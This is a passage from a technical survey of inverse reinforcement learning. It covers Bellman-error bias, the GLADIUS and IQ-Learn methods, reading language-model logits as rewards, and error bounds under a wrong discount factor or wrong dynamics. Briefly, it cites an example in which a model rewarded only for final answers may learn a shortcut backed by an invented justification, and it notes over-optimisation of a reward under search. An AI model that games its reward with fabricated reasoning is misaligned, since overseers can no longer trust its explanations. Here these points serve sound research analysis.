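The same variance appears, but it doesn't depend on G, so the best G is still the true average, R(s,a). The regression needs more data because of the noise, but it remains unbiased.

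IQ-Learn's penalty squares a quantity that includes the average of V(s') over possible next states. If an implementation replaces that average with the value of a single observed next state, the penalty also increases with the variance of V(s'), which pushes the values of possible next states closer together. The robot simulations used to test IQ-Learn are essentially deterministic, so this effect wouldn't show up in them.

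### Classification and a few regressions

van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, avoid the bias by never adjusting a function on both sides of the Bellman equation at once. Their input is a list of transitions, a known discount factor and a rule for fixing V. The rule is a set of weights μ(a|s) that add up to 1 in each state, and it requires the weighted average reward to be zero:

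Σ over a of μ(a|s) R(s,a) = 0

Putting all the weight on one action makes it an anchor action with a reward of zero. Applying the weights to the formula for the rewards that fit a softmax policy with λ = 1 gives

V(s) = Σ over a of μ(a|s) [γ E[V(s')|s,a] − log π(a|s)]

As with a single anchor action, exactly one bounded V solves this equation. The algorithm finds that V in these steps:

1. Train a classifier to predict the action from the state, which gives an estimate of π(a|s).
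2. Start with an estimate w(s,a) = 0 of the average next-state value.
3. For each transition, put the current w and the classifier's log-probabilities into the formula above to get V(s').
4. Regress these values on (s,a) to get a new w, and return to step 3 until w settles.
5. Compute V(s) in the same way and return R(s,a) = V(s) + log π(a|s) − γw(s,a).

The printed theorem omits γ from the last term, but the paper's algorithm includes it. Each regression uses fixed targets from the previous round, so the variance of V(s') can't bias the result.

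The weights decide which feasible reward comes out. The table applies two natural choices to the soft two-room agent.

| | True reward | Equal weights | Expert's own frequencies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, stay | −2.24 | −1.29 | −2.95 |
| 1, move | −1.02 | 1.29 | 0.15 |
| 2, stay | 0.98 | 1.79 | 0.07 |
| 2, move | −1.24 | −1.79 | −4.02 |
| Chance of trying a locked door from room 1 | 77% | 93% | 96% |

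Equal weights impose the same condition as the method of Kalweit and colleagues and give almost the same rewards. With the expert's frequencies as weights, the expert's average reward is zero in every state, and V(s) is the discounted entropy of its future choices. The true reward satisfies neither condition, and the rewards in both columns lead to wrong predictions of behaviour behind the locked door.

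van der Laan and colleagues prove that the error in w is at most about 1/(1 − γ) times the combined errors of the classifier and the regressions. The proof needs a regression model flexible enough to represent the exact target in every round. It also needs data that cover the states and actions an agent following μ would visit. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the sample size, but "a few" depends on γ. At γ = 0.97, the value in their experiments, each round removes 3% of the remaining error, so cutting it to a hundredth of its starting size takes about 150 rounds.

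They compared the method with a maximum entropy method that fits a reward by gradient steps, using three small grids with 100 runs each. On the hardest grid, the true reward was nonlinear and the maximum entropy method could fit only linear rewards. Their table gives an error there of 0.23 for their method and 0.83 for the other. Several figures differ between the text and the table. For the correlation with the true reward on that grid, the table gives 0.98 for their method and 0.56 for the maximum entropy method, but the text gives 0.73 and 0.83.

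The bigger difficulty is that van der Laan and colleagues scored reward recovery by comparing differences between Q-values in the same state, which the policy alone determines. A method could therefore get a perfect score after step 1 and then return any reward in the feasible set. The experiments also gave every method the true transition kernel, so they didn't test whether regressions can replace it. The results support the classifier, but the support for the rest of the algorithm comes from the proofs.

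### Correcting the bias during training

*An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL and Dynamic Discrete Choice Model* (Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain, 2025) introduces GLADIUS, an algorithm that trains Q with the Bellman error in the objective and subtracts an estimate of the variance. Its inputs are transitions, a discount factor and an anchor action a₀ whose reward g(s) is known in each state.

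GLADIUS trains two functions, usually neural networks. One is Q(s,a). The other, ζ(s,a), estimates the average soft value of the next state. The algorithm alternates between two updates:

1. Hold Q fixed and adjust ζ to reduce the average of (V(s') − ζ(s,a))².
2. Hold ζ fixed and adjust Q to reduce the average of −log π(a|s), where π is the softmax policy of Q. For transitions that use the anchor action, add (g(s) + γV(s') − Q(s,a))² − γ²(V(s') − ζ(s,a))².

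After training, the reward is R(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γζ(s,a).

The log-probability term fits the differences in Q between actions, and the anchor action's Bellman equation then determines V. The Bellman terms apply only to the anchor because only the anchor's reward is known. When ζ is exact, the subtracted square equals γ² Var[V(s')] on average, so subtracting it cancels the bias. In the gamble above, subtracting 0.81b² leaves (b − 1)², which is smallest at the correct value, b = 1.

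The correction depends on ζ averaging over similar situations. If every state in the data is different, a sufficiently flexible ζ can match each observed V(s') exactly, so the subtracted term becomes zero and the bias returns. A limit on how closely the network can fit individual data points prevents this.

GLADIUS returns the feasible reward that agrees with the assumed anchor, so a mistake about the anchor's reward carries over to the other rewards.

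Kang and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to the right Q-function, with an error that falls as 1/T in the number of updates T and 1/N in the number of transitions N. The objective isn't convex, so the proof uses the weaker Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. Under this condition, the squared slope is at least a fixed multiple of the distance above the minimum, so there are no flat spots above the minimum where the algorithm could get stuck. The condition holds for linear models with suitable features and for sufficiently wide, smooth neural networks. The networks in the bus experiments had two hidden layers of ten units each, so the result for wide networks may not cover them.

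### The bus-engine experiments

Kang and colleagues tested GLADIUS on a simulated version of Rust's bus problem. A bus has a mileage from 1 to 20. Each period the manager either maintains the engine, at a cost equal to the mileage, or replaces it for 5, which resets the mileage to 1. If the manager maintains the engine, the mileage rises by 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability. The discount factor is 0.95, and each bus runs for 100 periods.

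The table gives the average percentage error in the recovered reward over the decisions in the test data. Rust's nested method and ML-IRL, a likelihood method from 2023, had an advantage over the others because they were given the transition probabilities and the correct linear form of the reward. SAmQ simplifies the problem by grouping similar states. Behavioural cloning only fits the policy.

| Method | 50 buses | 1,000 buses | 5,000 buses |
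| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rust's nested method | 3.62 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| ML-IRL | 3.62 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| GLADIUS | 3.44 | 0.52 | 0.12 |
| SAmQ | 4.92 | 1.55 | out of memory |
| IQ-Learn | 114.13 | 112.98 | 119.18 |
| Behavioural cloning | 80.55 | 72.17 | 46.45 |

Surprisingly, GLADIUS beats methods that are given much more information. Kang and colleagues attribute this to the data being concentrated at mileages 1 to 5, where GLADIUS is accurate and where most of the test decisions fall. The anchor seems to be another reason. Kang writes in his lecture notes that replacement is the anchor in the bus problem and that its cost is given, not estimated. Replacements make up 443 of the 1,000 test decisions in the detailed results for 50 buses. GLADIUS puts their cost within 0.002 of the true value of 5, while the nested method and ML-IRL put it at about 4.8.

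With 50 buses, GLADIUS has an average error of about 6.2% on maintenance alone, against 3.5% for the nested method and 4.1% for ML-IRL. Its lower overall error therefore comes from replacement, the action whose reward it was apparently given. With 1,000 buses, GLADIUS has the lowest error on maintenance too, at about 0.5% against 1.2% for the nested method and 1.3% for ML-IRL.

GLADIUS is less accurate at mileages the manager rarely lets a bus reach. With data from 50 buses, it estimates the reward for maintaining an engine at mileage 10 as −13.7, while the true value is −10. The nested method estimates −9.7, because it uses a correct linear formula that extends to mileages that never appear in the data. Predicting what the manager would do if replacements became much more expensive would require reward estimates at those high mileages.

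Another test added irrelevant variables to the state, each with about 20 possible values, without labeling them as irrelevant. With 1,000 buses, GLADIUS's error rose from 1.24% with 2 extra variables to 11.35% with 100. SAmQ had slightly higher error with 2 and 5 extra variables and couldn't run with 20 or more. Methods that estimate the full transition kernel would have failed long before 100 variables, since ten give about 10^13 combinations.

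IQ-Learn's penalty explains much of its error of more than 100%. All the true rewards in the bus problem are −1 or lower, while a weak squared penalty makes the expert's average estimated reward zero. An estimate of zero everywhere would have an error of exactly 100%, and more data would not reduce it. Some of IQ-Learn's error may also be a harmless constant offset, which the percentage doesn't separate from mistakes that would affect predictions.

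Behavioural cloning has no penalty or anchor to fix V, so its objective is the same for every choice of V. The reward computed from its Q-function therefore depends on the network's initial weights and on when training stops.

### Good imitation with the wrong reward

Kang and colleagues separately tested imitation on three standard control tasks. On Lunar Lander with ten demonstrations, GLADIUS reached 104% of the expert's average score, IQ-Learn 105% and behavioural cloning 107%. On Cartpole, which involves balancing a pole on a moving cart, all three methods matched the expert with a single demonstration.

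They had predicted that behavioural cloning would be best at imitation because it isn't also trained to satisfy the Bellman equation, and they conclude that it was. The evidence for ranking the methods is weak, since GLADIUS had a higher average than behavioural cloning on Lunar Lander with one and three demonstrations, and most of the gaps between methods were far smaller than the variation in scores between episodes.

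The scores show that imitation depends little on the recovered reward. On the bus data with 1,000 buses, the same three methods had reward errors of 0.5%, 113% and 72%. All three fit the advantages by maximum likelihood or something close to it, and even a large error in V has no effect on the imitation score.

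## Language models: treating logits as Q-values

Behavioural cloning fits a softmax policy to demonstrations but does not determine the value of each state. Developers train language models in much the same way, with existing text as the demonstrations. At each position the network gives every token a score, called a logit, and the softmax of these scores gives the probabilities for the next token. A softmax policy has the same form, with Q-values in place of logits. Several research groups have therefore treated the logits as Q-values and used the soft inverse Bellman map to compute a reward for every token.

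### Text generation as a decision process

As before, the state is the text so far, and each action appends a token. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) describes the usual form of this model, which has no discounting and gives a single reward for the whole response at the end marker. The link to soft values appears earlier, in *From Credit Assignment to Entropy Regularization* (2018), which computes soft Q-values token by token from a given reward.

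We know the transition kernel exactly, because choosing a token always appends it to the text. The inverse map therefore requires no estimated dynamics and no average over next states, so the double-sampling problem does not arise. This is true only while the model writes all the text. If a user replies or a search tool returns a web page, the next state also depends on that reply or page, and the inverse map again requires an average over next states.

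### What the token rewards add up to

Take γ = 1 and λ = 1, and write ℓ(s,a) for the logit of token a after text s. If we treat ℓ as Q, the soft inverse Bellman map gives the reward R(s,a) = ℓ(s,a) − V(s'), where V is the soft value and s' is s with a appended. As for any softmax policy, this is the same as

R(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − V(s')

When we add up these rewards over a response, the values in the middle cancel, and what remains is the telescoping identity:

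total reward = V(start) − V(end) + log π(response)

Here π(response) is the product of the token probabilities.

Suppose a user asks how a film was, and the model outputs two tokens. The first is "very" (logit 2) or "not" (logit 1). After "very", the logits are 3 for "good" and 1 for "bad". After "not", they are 0 for "good" and 1 for "bad". The soft values are 2.31 at the start, 3.13 after "very" and 1.31 after "not", and we set V(end) to 0. The reward for "very" is 2 − 3.13 = −1.13, and the reward for "good" after it is 3. The fourth column of the table shows the rewards after we subtract 5 from both logits that follow "very".

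| Response | Probability | Token rewards | Token rewards, shifted logits | Total, both cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| very good | 64.4% | −1.13, 3 | 3.87, −2 | 1.87 |
| very bad | 8.7% | −1.13, 1 | 3.87, −4 | −0.13 |
| not good | 7.2% | −0.31, 0 | −0.31, 0 | −0.31 |
| not bad | 19.7% | −0.31, 1 | −0.31, 1 | 0.69 |

Each total is 2.31 plus the logarithm of the response's probability.

### Which token gets the credit

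The shift doesn't change any probabilities, so we couldn't detect it from any amount of the model's text. But it moves reward for "very good" from the second token to the first. This is potential shaping again, and in text it gives us especially wide freedom to move reward between tokens, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given state. We can even choose the constants so that every reward before the last token is zero. In the example, this means lowering the logits after "very" by 1.13 and those after "not" by 0.31. So the same model is consistent with both a reward for every token and a single reward at the end.

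The totals are more robust. Adding a constant to the logits at the start raises the total for every response to that prompt equally, so it preserves comparisons between responses to the same prompt but not between responses to different prompts.

Even the first kind of comparison requires a fixed end value. A network can output logits after any text, including a finished response, so the programmer has to set V(end) to zero explicitly. Rafailov and colleagues do this, as does *W2S-AlignTree* (2025), a method that searches for good responses during generation. If we instead computed V(end) from the network's logits, and got 10 after "very good" and 7 after "not bad", the difference between the two totals would change from 1.19 to −1.81.

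### Models trained on preferences

Rafailov and colleagues introduced this reading for models trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO uses pairs of responses in which a person preferred one to the other, and adjusts the language model directly, without a separate reward model. Training includes a penalty for departing from a reference model, usually the model as it was before DPO. With that penalty, the total reward for a response is V(start) plus the sum over its tokens of

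β log [π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)]

where π_ref is the reference model's policy and β, the weight of the penalty, plays the part of λ. V(start) cancels when we compare two responses to one prompt, and DPO fits the remaining difference to people's choices. So for these models the totals carry some information about what people prefer.

However, people chose between whole responses, so their choices don't identify which token earned the reward. Rafailov and colleagues score each token with the log ratio above. This score doesn't depend on the constants in the logits, but it is an advantage function, which is only one of the token rewards that fit the choices. In one example, they took a summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the entry-level job to a management position. The scores changed mainly at the false details. Rafailov and colleagues describe this evidence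 as qualitative.

Rafailov and colleagues also tested the scores with a search for high-probability summaries, using the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. Keeping five candidates at each step improved the win rate against the dataset's preferred summaries by 10–15%, as judged by GPT-4. With more candidates, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, which they interpret as a sign of over-optimising the reward.

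*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) analyses how training on one response changes the reward implied for another. The effect depends on coefficients that compare the two responses token by token. The coefficient for two positions is never negative if the same token occurs at both, but it can be negative if the tokens differ. This suggests that the effect of training on one wording may not carry over to another with the same meaning.

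### A reward model without reward training

In *Generalist Reward Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to any model trained to predict the next token. They prove that the model's logits maximise the version of IQ-Learn's objective that has no penalty. As we saw, this version leaves V free. They acknowledge that the true reward therefore cannot be recovered, and turn to comparisons between responses.

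Their first theorem bounds the error in these comparisons. If the model's log-probabilities are within ε of an expert's for every token in every context, the predicted preference between two responses of H tokens is off by at most λHε/2. For 1,000 tokens and λ = 1, this bound is informative only if ε is below 0.002, since a probability can't be off by more than 1. The theorem also assumes that the expert is soft-optimal for the true reward. By the telescoping identity, the expert's more frequent response to a prompt is then always the better one. For a model trained on web text, the expert is everyone who wrote that text, including people who repeat common mistakes.

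They tested their method, EndoRM, on RM-Bench, where a reward model must pick the better of two responses. All the training-free methods used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table gives accuracy in percent for EndoRM, two purpose-trained reward models and two methods that ask the language model to judge the responses.

| Method | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EndoRM | 86.9 | 74.4 | 49.4 | 70.2 |
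| Skywork-Reward-8B (trained) | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward (trained) | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| Generative Verifier (asks "is it good?") | 70.7 | 65.3 | 57.8 | 64.6 |
| GenRM-Pairwise (asks "which is better?") | 70.3 | 62.3 | 51.7 | 61.4 |

EndoRM leads the best trained model by 0.1 points. On hard pairs it did no better than guessing, and both methods that prompt for a verdict beat it. It scored 91.2% on safety and 84.7% on chat, but only 56.7% on mathematics and 53.2% on code. On Multifaceted-Bench, which tests many user preferences, it averaged 59.3%, against 56.9% for GenRM-Pairwise. Because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had already been tuned to follow instructions, these scores don't show what next-token prediction on raw text provides by itself.

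The tested score also differs from the one in the theory. Li, Xu and colleagues multiply each token's reward by a weight that shrinks over the response, reasoning that early tokens influence later ones. On RM-Bench, the weight falls by 7% per token until it reaches a floor of 0.03 at the 50th token. On Multifaceted-Bench, it falls by 5% per token with no floor.

With unequal weights, the values in the middle no longer cancel, so the score depends on the arbitrary constants in the logits. In the film example, a weight of 0.95 on the second token gives "very good" a score of 1.72 and "not bad" 0.64. Adding 25 to both logits after "very" changes no probability but lowers the score of "very good" to 0.47, which reverses the ranking. The benchmark results may therefore partly reflect how training set these constants, which could help or hurt accuracy in ways the theorem doesn't cover.

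Li, Xu and colleagues also present verdict-based methods as special cases of their formula. One such method uses the probability of answering "Yes" to "Is the answer correct?". Its starting text includes the response being evaluated, so V(start) differs between responses and doesn't cancel when we compare them. The formula therefore ranks responses by "Yes" probability only if we drop V(start).

### Training a model on its own reward

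Computing a reward from a model and then training the same model on it is circular if training includes the usual entropy bonus. The model is already soft-optimal for its own reward, so training on that reward cannot improve it. Li, Xu and colleagues use this argument to explain why a second round of training would not help, but it applies equally to the first round if the entropy bonus is kept.

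Their second theorem leaves out the entropy bonus. The best policy then always gives the most probable response, since the total reward is the log-probability plus a constant. They prove that this policy's return is below the expert's by at most an amount proportional to H, while their bound for the original model grows with H². Both are upper bounds, so they don't show that the original model loses more. If we include the bonus, which the expert supposedly values, the original model's loss is at most λHε, which is also linear in H.

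In practice, a penalty usually keeps the trained model close to the original. With λ = 1 and penalty weight κ, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to

π(response)^(1 + 1/κ)

so training makes likely responses likelier. With κ = 1, the share of "very good" rises from 64% to 89%. Li, Xu and colleagues used κ = 0.01, for which the exponent would be 101 without their token weights.

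They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way on mathematics problems, and its average score on five benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8. The largest gain was on Minerva, from 12.1 to 22.8, and the smallest was on AIME 2024, from 19.0 to 20.4. The reward could hardly have depended on whether the answers were correct, because the weight on the 200th token was about 0.00004. In the sample they print, the original model starts writing Python code and the trained model gives a clear solution, so some of the gain may come from more orderly responses. They compare the result only with the untrained model, so another reward that favours typical text might have done as well. They also warn that this kind of training could amplify a model's biases.

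Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, start from the same equivalence with IQ-Learn but drop the value terms. A sum of log-probabilities favours short responses, because every extra token lowers it. They therefore score each token by its log-probability in a fine-tuned model minus its log-probability in a copy saved halfway through fine-tuning, which measures what the second half of training changed. When they changed a multiplier in a worked wage calculation from 1.2 to 2.2, the wrong digit got a low score. They report that further training on these scores improved on the fine-tuned models in instruction-following tests.

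The guarantee is weaker than it looks. It subtracts 2H times the largest error in a token's reward from the guaranteed improvement, where H is the number of tokens. With 500 tokens, an error of 0.01 lowers the guaranteed improvement by 10 units of reward. The error is measured against the true token reward, which can't be determined from the demonstrations.

In a successor paper, *LC-ERD*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) address the problem that likely text may be wrong, which they call "mimetic bias". Their method samples several answers, keeps those that pass a check and builds a consensus from them. It then adds a shaping term based on how far the model is from that consensus. The logits' constants cancel out of the resulting reward. *LC-ERD* reports reasoning accuracy 8.5–14.2% above that of standard rewards of this type.

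But a fixed shaping term can't change which responses are optimal, so it can't remove the bias by itself. The improvement more likely comes from the rest of the procedure, which also pulls the model's logits towards those of the checked answers. Checking adds information about correctness that the original probabilities lack.

### Does the reward describe a goal?

Rafailov and colleagues conclude that a language model is always the optimal soft Q-function for some reward. But a program that picks letters at random according to their frequency in English is also soft-optimal for a reward, namely the logarithm of its own letter probabilities, so the existence of such a reward is not evidence that a model pursues anything.

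Logits can be Q-values in a stronger sense if they are trained to be. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) describes training a model's logits to approximate Q-values in a path-finding task, with a reward for reaching the target and a penalty for impossible steps. The reward is specified before training and determines the constants. Ordinary language models are not trained this way, and *Q-SFT* (2024) describes learning values as very different from predicting the next token.

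A reward read from ordinary logits would be more informative if it predicted behaviour in new circumstances. Suppose software blocks "good" after "very" in the film example. A model that chooses each token from its old probabilities still starts with "very" 73% of the time and then has to continue with "bad". An agent that knew about the block and pursued the recovered reward would start with "very" only 24% of the time, and its most common answer would be "not bad". This second prediction is the same for every choice of logit constants, because the totals are the same. The experiments described here measure how well the reward ranks responses or improves training, so they don't show which of these two ways a model would behave.

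Such a test is awkward with a real language model, because telling it about the block changes the prompt, and the logits after the new prompt give a new reward. Li, Xu and colleagues found that with instructions describing academic preferences, the reward picked the preferred response in 76.9% of academic pairs. With instructions for entertainment, the reward from the same network did so in only 30.4% of the same pairs. This would happen whether the model was imitating the kind of writer the prompt calls for or had a stable aim of following instructions, and we can't tell which from the recovered reward.

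## How errors in the inputs change the recovered reward

The inverse Bellman map needs a Q-function, a transition kernel and a discount factor, and most of the calculations so far used exact values for all three. In practice, we fit the Q-function to limited data, estimate the kernel by counting transitions, and often guess the discount factor. If we infer the Q-function from behaviour, it also depends on a model of how the agent turns rewards into actions, and no simple model is quite right for people.

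### Errors in the Q-function

Suppose no entry of an estimate Q̂ is more than ε away from the true Q. Subtracting one inverse Bellman map from the other gives

R̂(s,a) − R(s,a) = [Q̂(s,a) − Q(s,a)] − γ E[max over a' of Q̂(s',a') − max over a' of Q(s',a')]

The first bracket is at most ε in size, and so is the averaged difference between the maxima, as in the contraction proof. So no reward is off by more than (1 + γ)ε.

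Conversely, a reward error of ε changes the optimal Q-function by at most ε/(1 − γ), as we saw when fitting state-only rewards. Both bounds also hold for an entropy-regularised agent, because the soft value satisfies the same inequality as the maximum.

At γ = 0.99 the two factors are 1.99 and 100, which makes computing R from Q look like the safe direction. But Q-values can be 100 times as large as rewards, so an error that is small next to Q may be large next to R. Combining (1 + γ)ε with the fact that no |Q| exceeds the largest |R| divided by 1 − γ, we get

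relative error in R ≤ (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) × relative error in Q

where each relative error is the largest error divided by the largest true value. At γ = 0.99 the factor is 199.

The errors in the two-room example can reach this limit. Let every reward be 1 and γ be 0.99, so that every Q-value is 100. Suppose a network estimates these values to within 1%, giving 100 for staying in room 1, 101 for moving out of it, and 99 for both actions in room 2. The map then returns rewards of 0.01 for staying and 2.99 for moving in room 1, and 0.99 for staying and −0.99 for moving in room 2. Both rewards for moving are off by 1.99.

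If the network had instead been 1 too high everywhere, each reward would have been off by only 0.01. Larger reward errors occur when the network's error differs between a state and the states that follow it, and fitting each state separately does not specifically discourage such differences.

### A wrong kernel or a wrong discount

Now let Q be exact and the kernel wrong. The reward error is γ times the difference between the true and the assumed average of V(s'). It is at most

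γ × d × (largest V − smallest V)

where d is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two kernels give to any set of next states. Suppose the door really sticks on half of all attempts, but the observer thinks it always works. The true rewards for moving are −0.1 and −2.1, and the observer computes −1 and −1.2. Both are off by 0.9, which is exactly 0.9 × 0.5 × 2.

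Each attempt at the door leads to a room whose value is 8 or 10 with equal probability. If the observer estimates the kernel from 100 attempts, the average value of the next room has a standard error of 0.1, which leads to an error of about 0.09 in the reward for moving out of room 1. This error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of attempts.

A wrong discount factor γ̂ gives an error of (γ − γ̂) E[V(s')] in the recovered reward, which depends on how large the values are and not only on how much they vary. The table shows the two-room calculation repeated with the door working and γ̂ = 0.8 instead of 0.9.

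| Room and action | Target Q | Reward at 0.9 | Reward at 0.8 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, stay | 5 | −2.2 | −1.4 | 0.8 |
| 1, move | 8 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2, stay | 10 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2, move | 6 | −1.2 | −0.4 | 0.8 |

Each reward has risen by a tenth of the value of the next room, and the reward for staying in room 2 has doubled.

An observer who also plans with γ̂ = 0.8 won't notice the error. The theorem behind the inverse map holds for any discount and any kernel, so planning with the same wrong model returns the four target Q-values exactly. The error appears only when someone else uses the rewards with the correct model. At γ = 0.9, the rewards in the fourth column make staying in room 2 worth 20 instead of 10.

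### When only behaviour is available

These errors are bounded because the Q-function fixes V. Behaviour doesn't fix it. An observer who assumes γ̂ can choose any function v and report v(s) − γ̂ E[v(s')] + λ log π(a|s). Subtracting the true reward leaves

(potential shaping with Φ = v − V) + (γ − γ̂) E[v(s')]

The observer already faced the ambiguity from shaping. The second term is new, and it can be arbitrarily large whenever γ̂ ≠ γ because the policy does not bound v. An error in the transition function adds a similar term. This is why Skalse and Abate find that even mild errors in the discount factor or the transition function may cause very large errors in the inferred reward, although the bounds above look reassuring.

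An anchor action determines v, but a wrong discount still causes errors in the recovered reward. In the soft two-room example with λ = 1, suppose the observer knows the true rewards for staying, −2.24 and 0.98. With the right discount, the three-step method from the section on anchors gives −1.02 for moving out of room 1. With γ̂ = 0.8, it gives −0.03, and the reward for leaving room 2 changes from −1.24 to −2.23. The observer then predicts that an agent in room 1 will try a locked door 90% of the time, while the true figure is 77%. An observer who had the soft Q-values and used the same wrong discount would have predicted 81%.

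We cannot estimate γ from a single softmax policy if the reward can take any value for each state and action, because for every γ̂ and every v, some reward fits the policy perfectly. In their 2026 paper on statistical inference, van der Laan and colleagues treat the discount as known and note that identifying it takes further assumptions or other sources of information.

If we trust the anchor, we can infer the discount from how often the locked-in agent tries the door. The predicted chance of trying it falls steadily as γ̂ rises, from 90% at γ̂ = 0.8 to 77% at 0.9 and 32% at 0.95. But we then can't use the same behaviour to check whether the anchor was right.

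### Choosing a shorter horizon on purpose

Some researchers deliberately use the wrong discount factor. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* argues that with few demonstrations, a discount factor below the expert's true one can produce a policy closer to the expert's because it reduces overfitting. With a lower discount factor, fewer policies can be optimal across the possible rewards, so a small dataset is less likely to lead to the wrong one.

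The paper's main theorem makes this a trade-off. Let rewards lie between 0 and Rmax, let N be the number of observed state-action pairs, and let |Π| be the number of policies that can be optimal at γ̂. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy's loss is at most

2Rmax/(1 − γ̂)² × √(log(|S||Π|/δ)/(2N)) + Rmax (γ − γ̂)/((1 − γ)(1 − γ̂))

The first term grows with γ̂ and the second falls to zero as γ̂ approaches γ, so the best choice may lie in between.

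I would not put much weight on the formula, though that is a judgement about the proof and not about the advice.

The count |Π| starts at one when γ̂ = 0 and rises from there only if all the candidate rewards agree on which action gives the highest immediate reward in each state. Without that restriction, every deterministic policy is optimal at every discount under a reward that favors exactly the actions it chooses. The first term also bounds the distance between the true reward and the nearest reward that fits the data, and an algorithm may well return a different one. The bound is also loose, since with γ = 0.99 and γ̂ = 0.9 the second term alone is 90 Rmax, while no policy can lose more than 100 Rmax.

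The experiments are better evidence. They used two kinds of grid task, each in a simpler and a harder version, with a true discount factor of 0.99 and two standard algorithms. Error was the number of states in which the learned policy chose a different action from the expert. For every task and every amount of data, the discount factor that gave the lowest error was below 0.99. Holding back a fifth of the demonstrations and picking the discount factor whose learned policy best predicted them worked almost as well as choosing it with full knowledge of the expert.

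With plenty of data, the linear-programming algorithm also did well at very low discounts, where it does little more than copy the expert state by state. These results all concern imitation, and nobody compared the recovered rewards with the true ones. A shortened horizon adds the error term (γ − γ̂) E[v(s')] to the recovered rewards.

### Where the policy jumps

The two bounds at the start of the section show that rewards and optimal Q-functions vary continuously with each other. The optimal policy can change abruptly, as we saw when Xu's construction broke a tie in room 1. Raising one of several tied Q-values by ε changes the reward by at most (1 + γ)ε, but an agent that had been taking another of the tied actions must switch to remain optimal.

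Randomising evenly over the best actions doesn't help. If m actions tie and the tie then breaks in favour of one, the probability of choosing that action rises from 1/m to 1. The policy therefore changes by a total variation distance of (m − 1)/m, which is at least a half.

Small reward errors can change the best action in a state only if another action is nearly as good. A reward error of at most ε moves each Q-value by at most ε/(1 − γ), so the best action stays the same if its Q-value exceeds the others by more than 2ε/(1 − γ). In the two rooms, where the gaps are 3 and 4, this guarantees that the best actions stay the same for any reward error below 0.15. The bound is conservative, since it would actually take errors of about 1.05 to change a best action.

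A jump in the optimal policy also has little effect on the agent's total reward. An error of ε in the reward changes any policy's total by at most ε/(1 − γ), so an agent that optimises the wrong reward loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) under the right one. The jump matters when the reward leaves out something people care about. In Xu's example, a language model is rewarded only for a correct final answer. A sound derivation and a shortcut with an invented justification then earn the same reward, and noise in the reward can determine which one the model learns to prefer. This sensitivity can also be useful, because a small bonus for the wanted behaviour is enough to break the tie.

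Entropy regularisation removes the jump. A reward change of ε moves the soft Q-values by at most ε/(1 − γ), and the softmax formula turns that into a bounded change in probabilities. Xu proves that the total variation distance between the old and new policies in any state is at most

ε/(2λ(1 − γ))

In the tied version of room 1, raising the Q-value of staying from 8 to 8.01 increases the agent's probability of staying from 50% to 50.25% when λ = 1, and from 50% to 99.995% when λ = 0.001. The probability is still a continuous function of the Q-value, but an observer would call the second change a jump.

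With a larger λ, the agent gives up more reward. Counting the bonus, the soft-optimal policy does at least as well as the ordinary optimal one. Without the bonus, it therefore falls short by at most the total bonus it receives, which never exceeds λ log|A|/(1 − γ). For two actions, λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, this limit is 6.9. The actual loss in the two rooms is much smaller. Given the original rewards, the soft-optimal agent collects about 9.25 from room 2 instead of 10.

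### States the demonstrations never reach

Suppose a deterministic expert starts in room 2 and stays there. In the demonstrations, the expert never visits room 1 or tries the door. Room 1's rewards then matter only because they affect whether leaving would have been worthwhile, and the observer may not know where the door leads.

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, study this situation for problems with a fixed number of periods. The earlier definition of the feasible set required the expert's policy to be optimal in every state, which can't be checked for states missing from the dataset. Their definition requires only that the policy earn the maximum return from its actual starting point, so the feasible set no longer depends on what the expert would do in states it never reaches.

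The transition kernel remains a problem because deciding whether the expert is optimal requires knowing where the untried actions would have led. Even unlimited data leave a whole family of possible kernels, which agree on the state-action pairs the data cover and differ elsewhere. Lazzati and colleagues therefore bound the feasible set with an inner set and an outer set. The inner set contains the rewards that make the expert optimal under every kernel in the family, and the outer set contains those that do so under at least one. They prove that no tighter bounds can be learned from such data.

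Lazzati and colleagues' algorithm, PIRLO, estimates both sets from finite data. It widens the family of kernels to allow for sampling error, so that with high probability the inner estimate contains only feasible rewards and the outer estimate contains all of them. PIRLO can then classify a proposed reward as feasible, infeasible or undecided. It can therefore be used to check rewards recovered by other algorithms, which they test on highway driving data.

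PIRLO needs data for this check, and halving the error takes about four times as many trajectories from the policy that explores the environment. One term in the required number of these trajectories grows with the sixth power of the number of periods. The number of expert trajectories doesn't depend on the target accuracy, because a deterministic expert reveals its action in a state the first time it visits that state.

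If the only data come from the expert, the inner set shrinks to a rather uninteresting one, in which every reward function gives the expert's action at least as high a reward as any other action in the same state. This is because an untried action might lead exactly where the expert's action leads, in which case its reward can't be higher.

For example, suppose staying in room 2 gives a reward of 1, trying the door gives 1.5, and every action in room 1 gives −10. With a working door and γ = 0.9, staying is best, since it is worth 10 and leaving is worth 0.6. But an observer who has never seen anyone try the door can't rule out that it is locked, in which case the agent could collect 1.5 each period by trying it repeatedly. So this reward is feasible but can never be certified as feasible. The rewards that can be certified encode little more than the expert's policy. Lazzati and colleagues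 show that knowing the effects of even one untried action can enlarge the set of certified rewards, provided those effects differ from those of the expert's action.

### The wrong model of behaviour

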